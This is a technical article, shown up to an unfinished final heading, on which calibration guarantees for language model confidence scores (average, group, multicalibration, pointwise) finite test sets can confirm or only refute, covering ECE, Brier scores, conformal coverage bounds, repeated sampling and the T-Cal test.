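# Which conditional calibration guarantees for language model confidence can be tested on finite evaluation sets

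## What does it mean for a language model's confidence to be calibrated, and for that to be testable?

Calibration is agreement between the probabilities a forecaster states and how often the predicted events happen. If a weather service is calibrated, it rains on 80% of the days for which it forecasts an 80% chance of rain. According to *T-Cal* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2022), meteorologists suggested comparing forecasts with outcomes in this way in the early 1900s, and statisticians, physicians and psychologists later adopted the idea. Language models can also attach probabilities to their answers. If a model is calibrated, the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time.

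People who act on a model's confidence usually need more than average calibration. A nurse who asks about doses in Portuguese gains little from a guarantee that holds only when all questions in all languages are averaged together. Stronger guarantees are easy to state but harder to check, because an evaluator has only a finite set of graded answers, which is enough to test some of these guarantees but not others.

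### Questions, answers, confidences and grades

Testing calibration starts with a table of graded answers. In the set-up used in *QA-Calibration of Language Model Confidence Scores* (Manggala, Mastakouri and colleagues, 2024), each row holds a question, an answer, a confidence between 0 and 1, and a grade of 1 (correct) or 0 (incorrect). The rows come from a population defined by the process that supplies the questions, the model that answers them, the method that assigns the confidence, and the grader that marks the result. Most of the statistical analysis below assumes that the rows are independent draws from that population. Five answers to the same question are not five independent rows, because answers to one prompt often share mistakes (Dey, Kumar and colleagues, 2026, *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?*).

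Confidence has three main sources. Verbalized confidence is a number the model writes when asked how likely its answer is to be right. Token-probability confidence comes from the probabilities the model computes for each possible next token, such as the probability of "True" after the model is asked whether the answer is true. Sampling confidence is the share of repeated answers to the same question that agree in meaning.

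These confidence signals can have very different calibration errors for the same model. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Matta, Naphade and Zou, 2026) tested a reasoning model from the Qwen family on 1,500 short factual questions. The calibration error, where 0 is perfect, was 0.251 for agreement among 16 samples, 0.778 for verbalized confidence and 0.700 for token-probability confidence. A claim that a model is calibrated therefore needs to specify the signal. It also needs to specify when the model was asked for its confidence. *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) separates confidence stated before the model reasons, which estimates its chance of solving the question, from confidence stated afterwards, which estimates whether this particular answer is right.

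### Four strengths of calibration

Here $C$ is the confidence, $Y$ is the grade, and $X$ is everything recorded about a row before anyone grades it: the question, the answer, the language, and perhaps the user.

Average calibration means that among all answers with confidence $p$, a share $p$ is correct:

$$P(Y=1 \mid C=p)=p \quad \text{for every } p.$$

Group calibration is the same property inside one named group $G$, such as medical questions or questions in Swahili:

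$$P(Y=1 \mid C=p,\ X \in G)=p \quad \text{for every } p.$$

Multicalibration is group calibration for every group in a stated family $\mathcal{G}$ at once. The groups may overlap, so a single question can count as medical, as Swahili and as short:

$$P(Y=1 \mid C=p,\ X \in G)=p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ and every } G \in \mathcal{G}.$$

Pointwise calibration means that the confidence equals the true probability of a correct answer for every individual question:

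$$C(X)=P(Y=1 \mid X).$$

Four question-and-answer pairs from Manggala and colleagues show how average, group and pointwise calibration differ. Each pair is equally likely to come up and has confidence 0.8, while the true chances of being correct are 0.6, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0. These chances average 0.8, so average calibration is perfect. But if one user asks only the two harder questions and another only the two easier ones, they see accuracies of 0.65 and 0.95. Changing the confidences to 0.65 for the harder pairs and 0.95 for the easier ones calibrates both groups, but pointwise calibration still fails because the pair with a true chance of 0.6 has confidence 0.65.

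Calibration on medical questions implies nothing about other questions, so it does not guarantee calibration on average. If disjoint groups cover the whole population and confidence is calibrated on each, however, it is also calibrated on average. The strongest case is a family with a separate group for every item, which Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026) note turns multicalibration into pointwise calibration in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*.

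That last step is very large, because a question and its answer together usually settle the grade. For example, "lira" is either correct or incorrect as the currency of Hungary. Pointwise calibration then allows only confidences of 0 and 1, so the model must know whether each answer is correct. Confidence stated before reasoning is less restricted, since the same model may solve a question on some attempts and miss it on others. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) uses the phrase "a utopic goal" for the strictest level of a similar hierarchy that medical statisticians have for risk models.

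A group must also be identifiable before the answers are graded. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) introduced multicalibration as a standard of fairness for predictions such as loan repayment. The paper describes an auditor who waits for the outcomes and then produces a set of people who did better than predicted. The algorithm may have overlooked these people, or they may have been lucky. The paper therefore admits only groups whose membership someone can compute from the data about each individual. Matta and colleagues ignore this restriction when they argue that a calibrated model is always miscalibrated on the questions it gets wrong. Their claim is true, but it also holds for an ideal forecaster, because some events given an 80% chance don't happen.

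### Minutes and hours

Average calibration can hide a complete and predictable failure on one kind of question. Dey and colleagues, whose RADAR framework repairs and audits confidence, give an example in which every answer gets confidence 0.8 and 80% of the answers are right. The wrong 20% all confuse minutes with hours. In the group of time conversions, accuracy is 0, so the calibration gap (accuracy minus mean confidence) is −0.8. On all other questions, the gap is +0.2. Weighted by each group's share of the questions, the two gaps cancel, so average calibration is perfect.

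Adjusting the confidence does not fix the miscalibration on conversions, because a rule based only on confidence changes every answer with the same confidence by the same amount, whether or not the question is a conversion. If the model had started at 0.9 for every answer, lowering it to 0.8 would correct the average but leave the conversions miscalibrated.

This cancellation also happens in real measurements. Fedorova and colleagues took answers from Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, and adjusted the confidences until they were calibrated by topic. Computer-security answers with 70–80% confidence then appeared well calibrated, with mean confidence of 76.1% and accuracy of 74.7%. The researchers split those answers by the reasoning the model wrote before answering. Accuracy was 50.0% where the model had weighed several plausible answers and 90.6% elsewhere, although mean confidence was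 about 76% in both groups.

### Error, ranking and coverage

Calibration is rarely exact, so evaluators measure the distance from it. The commonest measure is the expected calibration error (ECE), the average absolute difference between confidence and accuracy over confidence levels:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\mathbb{E}\,\big|\,P(Y=1 \mid C)-C\,\big|.$$

To estimate expected calibration error (ECE), evaluators usually sort answers into bins by confidence, take the absolute difference between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average these differences, weighted by the number of answers in each bin. *Calibration tests beyond classification* (2022) explains that this estimate is biased in small samples and usually comes out above zero by chance, even for a calibrated model. A raw ECE of 0.03 is therefore not enough to tell whether a model is calibrated.

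The Brier score is the mean squared difference between confidence and grade:

$$\mathrm{Brier}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(C_i-Y_i)^2.$$

The Brier score is lower when confidence is better calibrated and when it better separates right answers from wrong ones. In the minutes-and-hours population, a constant confidence of 0.9 scores 0.17 and the calibrated 0.8 scores 0.16. A confidence of 0 for conversions and 1 for everything else would score 0. ECE doesn't measure that last improvement, since it is already zero at 0.8.

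Ranking is a different property from calibration. It is usually measured by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so adding the same amount to each leaves it unchanged but can ruin calibration, as Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) observe in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*. A constant confidence can be perfectly calibrated, yet it ranks answers no better than chance. Van Calster and colleagues report a comparison of two British models of heart-disease risk on two million patients. The models ranked people almost equally well (AUROC 0.771 and 0.776), but the second overestimated risk. If treatment started at a predicted risk of 20%, the calibrated model would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, and the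 other would select 206.

Some methods give a set of candidate answers, called a prediction set, instead of a confidence number. Coverage is the probability that this set contains the right answer. For longer text from which a filter has removed doubtful claims, coverage is the probability that no false claim remains. Marginal coverage averages over all questions, while conditional coverage must hold within a group or for a single question. As with calibration, the average can meet its target while one group falls short. For example, if four-fifths of the questions are in English with 95% coverage and the rest are in other languages with 70%, marginal coverage is 90%. Coverage can be checked by counting the covered cases among $N$ independent ones, since this count follows a binomial distribution if the claimed level is true. *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications*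 (2026) shows that at $N=10$, a perfectly calibrated model can look overconfident or overcautious by luck alone.

### Calibrated for whose questions?

Every definition so far contains a probability that refers to a population. Matta and colleagues formally define calibration as a property of a confidence function paired with a distribution of questions and answers. If a nurse uses the minutes-and-hours model and half her questions involve converting times, its accuracy for her is 50% at a confidence of 80%. For a historian who never converts a time, the same model's accuracy at that confidence is 100%.

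This problem has long been familiar in medicine. Van Calster and colleagues describe a model for coronary artery disease built on 5,677 patients at 18 centers in Europe and America, 31% of whom had the disease. Although the disease was more common among 4,888 patients in Innsbruck, at 44%, the model's predictions for them were still too high and too extreme. Patient populations also change over time, as referral and treatment policies do.

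For a language model, the population includes the system prompt, the method of eliciting confidence and the grader, as well as the questions. Changing any of these produces a new population, and a calibration result from the old one may not hold. Stronger forms of calibration hold under more kinds of change. If each of several separate groups is calibrated, the average stays calibrated when the mix of groups shifts, provided that the questions inside each group stay the same. Pointwise calibration holds under any change in the mix of questions, as long as the model's chance of answering each question correctly stays the same, which is much of the reason for wanting it.

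### Testing, refuting, certifying

A calibration test is a rule that turns $n$ graded answers into one of two verdicts, "miscalibrated" or "no miscalibration found". Its false-alarm rate is the probability of the verdict "miscalibrated" when the model is in fact calibrated. Its power is the probability of that verdict when a violation of a given size is present. The tolerance, $\varepsilon$, is the largest calibration error that a claim allows. Since the evaluator does not know the true population, both probabilities have to hold in the worst case, which *Evidence, Calibration, and Stability* (2026) writes for tests in general as a supremum and an infimum. For calibration they become

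$$\sup_{P \text{ calibrated}} P(\text{alarm}) \le \alpha, \qquad \inf_{P:\ \text{error} > \varepsilon} P(\text{alarm}) \ge 1-\beta,$$

with $\alpha$ and $\beta$ both small, say 0.05.

A form of calibration is testable if some finite $n$, fixed in advance, achieves both. The result is distribution-free if that $n$ works for every distribution of questions and answers, with no smoothness or other modeling assumptions. A form of calibration is refutable but not testable if a valid test can expose some violations but no finite $n$ can rule out all of them.

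Passing a calibration test may be only weak evidence that a model is calibrated. Suppose a model gives 100 answers, each with confidence 0.8, and the evaluator flags it as miscalibrated if fewer than 72 or more than 88 are correct. This test flags a calibrated model about 3% of the time. It flags a model whose true accuracy is 75% only about 20% of the time, so it usually misses an overconfidence of five percentage points. *Universal Inference for Testing Calibration and Specification of Mean Estimates* (2025) found in simulations that, even with 50,000 cases, a test with a 5% false-alarm rate missed a small miscalibration about 40% of the time.

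Failing to find miscalibration is therefore not, by itself, evidence of calibration. Lee and colleagues make this point about their own test, but add that one may keep using a model as if it were calibrated until contrary evidence appears. That is defensible when the test had high power against errors that matter. Otherwise, the developer with the smallest test set benefits most, because they are the least likely to detect miscalibration.

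Certifying calibration reverses the burden of proof, because the whole confidence interval for the calibration error has to lie within the tolerance. If exactly 80 of the 100 answers are right, the observed gap is zero, but the 95% interval for accuracy runs from about 0.71 to 0.87, too wide to certify calibration at a tolerance of 0.05. With 800 right out of 1,000, the interval extends only about 0.025 on either side, and calibration can be certified at that tolerance. In *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?*, Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues (2025) turn this into a procedure for releasing a model. The developer trains on half the data, estimates the error on the other half, and keeps the model only if the estimate is below the tolerance by a safety margin. Otherwise, the developer gives every answer the same confidence, equal to the average accuracy.

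For properties that are refutable only, the required sample size depends on the violation, which is unknown beforehand. The test in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) maintains its false-alarm rate at any sample size, and its power against any particular miscalibrated model tends to 1 as the sample grows. This power guarantee is weaker than one that holds at a single sample size for all miscalibrated models.

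The asymmetry is greatest for pointwise calibration, which a finite test can refute but not confirm. Suppose a model answers ten time-conversion questions, chosen before grading, with confidence 0.8 and gets them all wrong. If the confidences were right, this would have a probability of about one in ten million, so the result would refute pointwise calibration. Ten results consistent with calibration, however, would not show whether the model is calibrated on currencies or drug doses. An evaluator can check only finitely many features, and *Model Comparison and Calibration Assessment* (2022) warns that when such a test fails to reject, one cannot be sure that calibration holds given everything in $X$. Dey and colleagues give the same warning about their audit for hidden groups: "Non-rejection does not certify a small residual".

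## Can a finite test set show that confidence is right for each individual question?

A finite test set cannot show that confidence is right for each question if the evaluator grades one answer per question and assumes nothing about how the model behaves on similar questions. Two models can then produce the same test results even though one has the right confidence for every question and the other has it for none. Asking each question more than once lets the evaluator test confidence in the model's chance of solving the question, but not confidence in one particular answer.

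### Two worlds with the same grades

Suppose a model gives confidence 0.7 before answering each question. In world A, it has an independent 70% chance of answering each question correctly, so its confidence is pointwise calibrated. In world B, it always answers a fixed 70% of the questions correctly and always fails on the other 30%. Its confidence is then 0.3 too low for the questions it can answer and 0.7 too high for the rest, an average absolute error of 0.42.

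An evaluator now draws 1,000 different questions at random and grades one answer to each. In world A, each grade is "correct" with probability 0.7, independently of the others. In world B, each question independently has a 70% chance of being one the model can answer, so its grade is also "correct" with probability 0.7. Any given pattern of 1,000 grades therefore has the same probability in both worlds.

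An evaluator who guesses which questions the model gets wrong can check the grades on just those questions. This can catch particular B worlds, such as one where all the failures are time conversions, so pointwise calibration remains refutable. But world B is a large collection of worlds, one for each way of choosing the 30% of questions the model fails. If chance makes that choice separately for each question, the distribution of the data, averaged over all the B worlds, is exactly that of world A. A test that raises a false alarm 5% of the time in world A therefore raises an alarm 5% of the time on average across the B worlds, and in at least one of them its power is no more than 5%. This is true at every sample size, so pointwise calibration is not testable, because testability requires high power against every large violation.

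Zhao, Ma and Ermon (2020), in *Individual Calibration with Randomized Forecasting*, prove a general version for forecasts of numerical outcomes. Suppose a non-random forecaster sometimes passes a test of its calibration on a population in which no input repeats. They show that there is another population where the forecaster is badly miscalibrated on almost every input, yet passes the test at least as often. So no training method can guarantee pointwise calibration either, because its guarantee would amount to such a test.

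Average calibration does limit how large the hidden error can be. If answers with confidence $p$ are right a share $p$ of the time, the average pointwise error among them is at most $2p(1-p)$, which is the error in world B. That is 0.42 at a confidence of 0.7, but 0.095 at 0.95 and about 0.02 at 0.99. The problem is therefore worst for middling confidences. (Average calibration has a related difficulty of its own when no two confidences are equal.)

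### Prediction sets for every question

Statisticians studied the same problem for prediction sets. Conformal prediction, which uses past cases to decide how large the sets must be, guarantees marginal coverage for any population. Because marginal coverage can hide poor coverage for a particular group, *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (Vovk, 2012) examined stricter guarantees.

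The most demanding alternative is coverage for each question separately. With $R$ for the right answer and $S(X)$ for the prediction set, this means

$$P(R \in S(X) \mid X=x) \ge 1-\alpha \quad \text{for every population and almost every } x.$$

Such a guarantee is nearly worthless for questions that never repeat. Vovk proved that the prediction set must then include each possible answer, however implausible, with probability at least $1-\alpha$. For a multiple-choice question with four options and a 95% target, the set contains at least 3.8 options on average. If the answer is a number, the intervals become infinitely long, as *Distribution Free Prediction Bands* (Lei and Wasserman, 2012) also showed.

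*Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (Tibshirani, Barber and Ramdas, 2026) shows why with a proof that changes the right answer to one question and leaves the rest of the population alone. If the chance of drawing that exact question is zero, the change doesn't affect the sample, so the method returns the same sets. But the set for that question must also cover the new answer. Since the new answer could have been any answer, the set must cover every possible answer.

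Tibshirani and colleagues derive the result from a theorem that Kraft published in 1955 and credited to Le Cam. Under this theorem, a test's worst-case power cannot exceed its false-alarm rate by more than the distance between the two hypotheses, once each hypothesis includes all mixtures of its members. Mixing the B worlds gives world A, so the distance here is zero and the test has no useful power. A method with guaranteed coverage for every question then does no better than one that ignores the question and returns all possible answers with probability $1-\alpha$ and none otherwise.

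### Every group above a minimum size

Perhaps coverage for every single question asks too much, and it would be enough to protect every sizable group. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, ask for coverage in every group that makes up at least a share $\delta$ of the population, whether or not anyone has thought of that group:

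$$P(R \in S(X) \mid X \in G) \ge 1-\alpha \quad \text{for every population and every } G \text{ with } P(X \in G) \ge \delta.$$

There is an easy way to achieve this, which is to demand marginal coverage of $1-\alpha\delta$. The proof takes one line. For any group $G$ of at least the minimum size,

$$\alpha\delta \;\ge\; P(\text{miss}) \;\ge\; P(\text{miss and } X \in G) \;=\; P(X \in G)\,P(\text{miss} \mid X \in G) \;\ge\; \delta\,P(\text{miss} \mid X \in G),$$

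and dividing by $\delta$ shows that the group's miss rate is at most $\alpha$.

With $\alpha=0.05$ and $\delta=0.1$, every tenth of the population should get 95% coverage. Ordinary 95% sets miss 5% of cases, and if all those misses fall in one tenth of the population, half of that group's sets are wrong. To guarantee every tenth 95% coverage, the overall miss rate has to fall to $0.05 \times 0.1 = 0.005$, which means 99.5% marginal coverage. Even if every miss then falls in one tenth, that group still has 95% coverage.

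Higher coverage requires larger prediction sets. For a numerical prediction with normally distributed errors, a 99.5% interval is 43% wider than a 95% interval. The usual conformal method also needs at least 199 past cases to give a finite 99.5% interval, compared with 19 for a 95% interval. Protecting every group that makes up a hundredth of the population, instead of a tenth, requires at least 1,999 cases.

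Barber and colleagues then prove that, with one exception, if no input repeats, any method that protects all groups of size $\delta$ gives intervals at least as long, on average, as this crude approach could achieve with full knowledge of the population. The exception is to aim for a somewhat different marginal coverage and return an empty set at random some of the time. This can shorten the average interval, but it gives no more information about the individual case.

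The same one-line proof applies to a language model's error rate. If a model is wrong on at most 0.5% of questions overall, it is wrong on at most 5% of any group that makes up a tenth of them, including groups nobody has identified. An evaluator can check the overall rate by counting errors. However, the guarantee holds only for very accurate models.

Calibration has no equivalent shortcut, because it requires confidence to equal accuracy. Coverage may exceed its target, so a cautious developer can add protection by overshooting, but lowering confidence to suit one group makes the model underconfident on another. In world B, lowering every confidence from 0.7 to 0.1 would nearly fix the questions the model always gets wrong, but it would leave a gap of +0.9 on the questions it always gets right. The questions it always gets wrong make up 30% of the population, so testing calibration on all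 groups above 10% is no more feasible than testing it on single questions. Zhao and colleagues prove a similar negative result for all groups above a minimum size.

### An interval for one question's chance

An evaluator might ask only for a range for the model's chance of being right on each question, such as 0.6 to 0.8, rather than a verdict on its stated confidence. *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?* (Barber, 2020) studies such intervals for outcomes that are either 0 or 1. A 95% interval in this setting only has to contain the true chance for 95% of new questions on average.

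Even so, she proves that if no question repeats, the interval must also contain the grade, 0 or 1, at least 95% of the time. In world A, the ideal interval would be a narrow band around 0.7. But the data are equally compatible with a B world, where the true chance is always 0 or 1, and the interval must be valid there too.

Barber also gives a minimum average length. When every question has the same chance $t$, and both $t$ and $1-t$ exceed $\alpha$ (itself below one half), the bound is

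$$\text{average length} \;\ge\; 1-\frac{\alpha}{2\min(t,\,1-t)}.$$

For world A at the 95% level, this comes to about 0.92, compared with a length of 1 for the full interval from 0 to 1. The formula does not depend on the sample size. With 10,000 grades, an evaluator can estimate the model's average accuracy in world A to within about 0.009, but can say almost nothing about its chance of answering the next question correctly.

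In *Distribution-free inference for regression*, Lee and Barber (2021) show that their lower bound on the length of such intervals stays the same even if the evaluator knows exactly which questions users ask and how often. Usage logs therefore don't help, because the evaluator still doesn't know how the model's chance of success varies from one question to another.

### Assuming smoothness, or naming the groups

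One way out is to assume that similar questions have similar chances of success. This excludes B worlds in which questions the model always answers and questions it never answers lie side by side. The evaluator can then pool the grades of a question's neighbors to estimate its chance. Barber gives the standard rate for this: the width of the interval shrinks in proportion to

$$n^{-\beta/(2\beta+d)},$$

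where $d$ is the number of features that describe a question and $\beta$ measures how smoothly the chance changes with them. For $\beta=1$, which means that a small change in the features can change the chance only in proportion, halving the width takes 16 times as much data with two features. With ten features it takes 4,096 times as much. Language models usually represent text with hundreds or thousands of numbers, so smoothness at this level gives very little in practice unless a few features capture what makes a question hard.

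Lee and Barber point out that the evaluator also has to know $\beta$ in advance. Zhao and colleagues object that such assumptions are usually hard to verify. Smoothness is hard to verify here because World A, which is perfectly smooth, produces the same grades as many B worlds that are not smooth at all. Stronger assumptions give stronger guarantees. Tibshirani and colleagues note that under the textbook linear model with normally distributed errors, the ordinary prediction interval has exact coverage for every input, but few people would believe that model of a chatbot's mistakes.

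Another way out is to protect only certain groups. Barber and colleagues measure the richness of a family of groups by its VC dimension, the size of the largest set of points that the family can divide in every possible way. Useful guarantees are possible when the VC dimension is small compared with $\delta n/\log^2 n$. When it reaches about $2n+2$, the crude approach is again the best available. (This second result requires coverage for all data whose order carries no information, a slightly stronger condition than coverage for independent data.)

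Even "questions similar to this one" can be too rich a family of groups. Suppose an evaluator describes each question with 4,096 numbers and wants coverage in every ball, which is the set of questions within some distance of a central point. Balls in $d$ dimensions have VC dimension $d+1$, which is 4,097 here, so an evaluator with 2,047 or fewer cases cannot do better than the crude approach. Twenty named groups, by contrast, have a VC dimension of at most 4.

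Requiring coverage within named groups remains a standard response to the impossibility results. *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (2026) lists this among the partial ways around them, and several methods build it in. The evaluator gets no guarantee for groups that were not named.

Zhao and colleagues instead make the forecaster random. For each input, its forecasts are too high on some random draws and too low on others, with the right frequencies, and a sufficient condition for this can be verified on a finite dataset. But the property depends on the randomness, so averaging several forecasts for the same input destroys it. A forecaster can also have the property and still be useless. A nurse who sees one confidence number gains little from knowing that another draw would have erred in the other direction.

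### Asking the same question twice

All these impossibility results assume that questions don't repeat. Vovk notes that if one question repeats often, a method can ignore all other data and still give narrow predictions for it. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) shows that with a finite list of questions, an evaluator can treat each one separately, and the intervals shrink toward zero length as data accumulate.

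The number of possible questions is always finite because prompts have a maximum length, but it must also be small enough relative to the sample. Lee and Barber find that useful intervals are possible only if $M$, the number of distinct questions making up most of the population, is well below $n^2$, where $n$ is the sample size. The shortest possible width then scales as $M^{1/4}/n^{1/2}$. The limit depends on $n^2$ because a sample of $n$ questions contains about $n^2/2$ pairs, any of which could be a repeat. A sample of 1,000 from 10,000 equally likely questions misses most of them but still contains about 50 pairs of repeats, which are informative. A sample of 1,000 from a billion almost certainly contains none.

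With a language model, an evaluator can also create repeats on purpose by sending the same prompt in two fresh conversations. Repeats can distinguish the two worlds, which even a million single answers could not do. In world B, the two grades always agree. In world A, they agree with probability $0.7^2+0.3^2=0.58$. If an evaluator asks ten questions twice each, all ten pairs agree in world B, while in world A this happens only 0.4% of the time.

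The same idea works for any confidences. Let $\pi(X)$ be the model's chance of answering question $X$ correctly, and let $Y_1$ and $Y_2$ be the grades of two independent answers to it. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(Y_1-C)(Y_2-C) \mid X\big] = \big(\pi(X)-C\big)^2.$$

Averaging this product over randomly drawn questions estimates the average squared gap between confidence and chance, which is 0 in world A and 0.21 in world B. Lee and Barber build their intervals from the same quantity, using questions that happen to occur at least twice. Because the product is bounded, Hoeffding's inequality (a standard bound on the error of an average) gives a sample size that works for every population. About 1,150 questions, each asked twice, are enough to estimate the average squared gap to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. An evaluator who collects two answers per question can therefore test pointwise error,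 in this averaged sense, without distributional assumptions.

### A hundred answers per question

In *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) sampled 100 answers to each question from each of three small open-weight models, using seven question sets that covered facts, mathematics and general exams. The share of correct answers estimates the model's chance of answering that question correctly, with a standard error of at most 0.05. They call agreement between confidence and this chance "capability calibration", to distinguish it from calibration against the grade of a single answer.

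A single grade was a poor guide to how likely the model was to answer a question correctly. When Olmo-3-7B-Instruct answered trivia questions, success rates ranged from 0 to 1 both for questions where one sampled answer was wrong and for questions where it was right.

Yang and colleagues also prove that the average squared gap between confidence and chance equals the expected Brier score on single answers minus the average variance of each question's grades. Single grades are enough to estimate the Brier score but not the variance. In both world A and world B, a confidence of 0.7 has an expected Brier score of 0.21. In world A, all of it is variance, because the model's success is a matter of luck, while in world B all of it is error in the confidence. With $k$ answers per question, the evaluator can correct for the noise in the observed success rate $\hat\mu$ by subtracting $\hat\mu(1-\hat\mu)/(k-1)$.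 At $k=1$ this expression is zero divided by zero, so the correction is undefined, consistent with the impossibility result.

The researchers asked each model to state its chance of success before answering, and compared it with the observed success rate. On problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, Qwen3-8B had an average squared gap of 0.409, worse than the 0.280 expected from random confidences. A correction fitted to graded examples, which remapped the stated confidences without changing their order, reduced this to 0.133, still a typical gap of about 0.36 on a single question. On the MATH-500 problems, the larger gpt-oss-20b had an average squared gap of only 0.019 without correction, or a typical gap of about 0.14.

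These figures describe average questions from each set, and asking each question a hundred times adds no new ones. The AIME set had at most 90 problems, since they came from 2024 to 2026 and there are 30 a year. *Blind Spots* (2026), a comparison of small and frontier models on command-line tasks, also checks confidence stated in advance against success over repeated attempts. It correctly computes its margins of error by resampling whole tasks, because more attempts at one task give information only about that task.

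Repeating the test questions doesn't give the success rate on any individual question outside the test set. It supports only a claim about the average. For example, an average squared gap of 0.01 between confidence and success rate could mean that the two match exactly on 99% of questions and differ by 1 on the rest. If a user's question falls in that 1%, the test results may not reveal it. The evaluator could also ask that question 100 times, but would need its right answer to score the responses, and if the right answer is known, the user hardly needs the model's confidence.

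Like any calibration result, the success rate holds only for one way of running the model. So *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way* (2026), which uses repeated answers to train confidence, ties each estimate to a fixed answering policy.

If the model always gives the same answer to the same question, asking it again adds no information. Every grade is the same, so the chance of success is 0 or 1, and a confidence of 0.7 is wrong for every question by definition. The same is true of confidence in an answer the model has already given, since regrading that answer always gives the same result. Yang and colleagues therefore recommend capability calibration for predicting whether a model can solve a problem, and calibration against single grades for judging a particular answer. In the second case, the evaluator has only one grade per answer and has to group it with others.

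## Can a finite test set show that confidence is calibrated on average?

A finite test set can show that confidence is calibrated on average, to within a tolerance, if the model uses only a few distinct confidence values. If the values vary continuously, as token probabilities do, any test can miss even a large expected calibration error (ECE). The evaluator then has to assume that accuracy changes smoothly with confidence, or choose an error measure that ignores very fine detail.

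### Errors that cancel between neighbors

Checking average calibration directly requires several answers with exactly the same confidence. Token probabilities have many decimal places, so 1,000 answers usually have 1,000 different confidences, with only one grade for each. The two-worlds problem therefore applies to confidence values as it does to questions.

Evaluators usually group neighboring confidences into bins, but errors can cancel inside a bin. Suppose a model's confidences are spread evenly between 0.6 and 0.8, and this range is split into intervals one billionth wide. In a random half of the intervals, accuracy is 0.1 higher than confidence, and in the rest it is 0.1 lower. The ECE without binning is 0.1. But a bin from 0.70 to 0.75 contains 50 million intervals, so its average accuracy almost exactly equals its average confidence.

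Narrower bins don't help. There are 200 million slivers, so the chance that at least two of 1,000 answers share one is about 0.25%. Each answer therefore almost always has a sliver to itself, where accuracy is equally likely to be 0.1 above or 0.1 below the stated confidence. Averaged over those two possibilities, the answer is graded correct with a probability equal to its confidence, just as it would be for a calibrated model.

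Lee and colleagues prove a general version as Proposition 5.1 of *T-Cal*. Let $r(p)=P(Y=1\mid C=p)-p$ be the error curve, which gives the calibration gap at each confidence. For every sample size $n$,

$$\inf_{\text{tests with false-alarm rate} \le \alpha}\ \ \sup_{P:\ r \text{ continuous},\ \mathrm{ECE}\ge 0.1} P(\text{no alarm}) \;\ge\; 1-\alpha.$$

The left side is the worst-case miss rate of the best possible test. A test that ignores the grades and raises an alarm at random 5% of the time misses 95% of miscalibrated models, and no test with the same false-alarm rate has a better worst case. The value 0.1 is arbitrary. Assuming the curve is continuous doesn't help, because it can still swing up and down any number of times between neighboring confidences. The bound covers every possible test, not only those that use binning. Some violations are still easy to detect, such as overconfidence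 of 20 points at every level. A finite test set can therefore refute average calibration but can't confirm it unless the evaluator adds a condition.

### Assuming a smooth error curve

One such condition limits how fast the error curve can change:

$$|r(p)-r(p')| \le L\,|p-p'|^{s}, \qquad 0<s\le 1.$$

The exponent $s$ measures smoothness, as $\beta$ did for questions, and smaller values allow rougher curves. This condition is more plausible than smoothness across questions because it concerns one number rather than the thousands that describe a text. It can still fail, since a model might write 80% by default and 83% only after some calculation, and its accuracy at these two neighboring values could differ sharply. Lee and colleagues give a rough argument that neural networks have smooth error curves, but it relies on an assumption they call "essentially unverifiable".

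Their test, T-Cal, sorts the $n$ answers into bins by confidence. With $U_i=Y_i-C_i$ for each answer and $n_b$ answers in bin $b$, it computes

$$T=\sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\left[\Big(\frac{1}{n_b}\sum_{i\in b}U_i\Big)^2-\frac{1}{n_b^2}\sum_{i\in b}U_i^2\right].$$

The first term in the brackets is the squared calibration gap observed in the bin. On average it overestimates the true squared gap, because chance alone produces a gap. For ten answers with confidence 0.7 from a calibrated model, it averages 0.021, as if the model had a gap of 0.14. The second term also averages 0.021 in this case, so the difference averages zero. When the square is multiplied out, the terms $U_i^2$ cancel, leaving only products $U_iU_j$ from two different answers. Asking a question twice gives the same kind of product, but here the second factor comes from another answer with similar confidence instead of a repeat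 of the question.

Without the correction, the statistic can be lower on average for a miscalibrated model than for a calibrated one, and Lee and colleagues construct an example. In their illustration with 10,000 cases, the formula for the number of bins gives about 4,300, so a typical bin holds two or three cases and the statistic is mostly noise. The miscalibrated model's true accuracies are closer to 0 and 1 than its confidences are. Its grades therefore vary less, which lowers the statistic by more than the miscalibration raises it.

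The best number of bins grows in proportion to $n^{2/(4s+1)}$, and the smallest ECE that the test reliably detects shrinks in proportion to

$$n^{-2s/(4s+1)}.$$

Lee and colleagues prove that no test can improve on this rate. For 10,000 answers, the appropriate number of bins is about 40 at $s=1$ and about 460 at $s=0.5$. Detecting an error half as large takes 5.7 times as many answers at $s=1$ and eight times as many at $s=0.5$. By comparison, halving the margin of error for an ordinary average takes four times as many.

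Since nobody knows $s$ in practice, an adaptive version of T-Cal repeats the test with 2, 4, 8 and more bins and raises an alarm if any of these runs does. For 10,000 answers there are 24 runs, each with a false-alarm rate of about 0.2%, which keeps the total below 5%. The thresholds came from simulations that resampled the model's confidences, marked each answer right with probability equal to its confidence, and recorded how large the statistic became. The adaptive version is only slightly less sensitive than a test with $s$ known.

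The false-alarm rate holds for any error curve, but power is guaranteed only if the curve is smooth and the confidences cover the whole range fairly evenly. The second condition excludes a model that gives nearly all its answers a confidence above 0.9.

In simulations with a rapidly alternating error curve, T-Cal missed far fewer violations than a test with a fixed number of bins, which could not detect swings narrower than a bin even as the sample grew. Lee and colleagues also tested image classifiers, all recalibrated by the same method, on 8,000 images each. T-Cal rejected calibration for one network with a raw binned ECE of 0.62%, but not for another with 1.13%, so a lower raw ECE is poor evidence that one model is better calibrated than another.

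### Confidence in steps of five points

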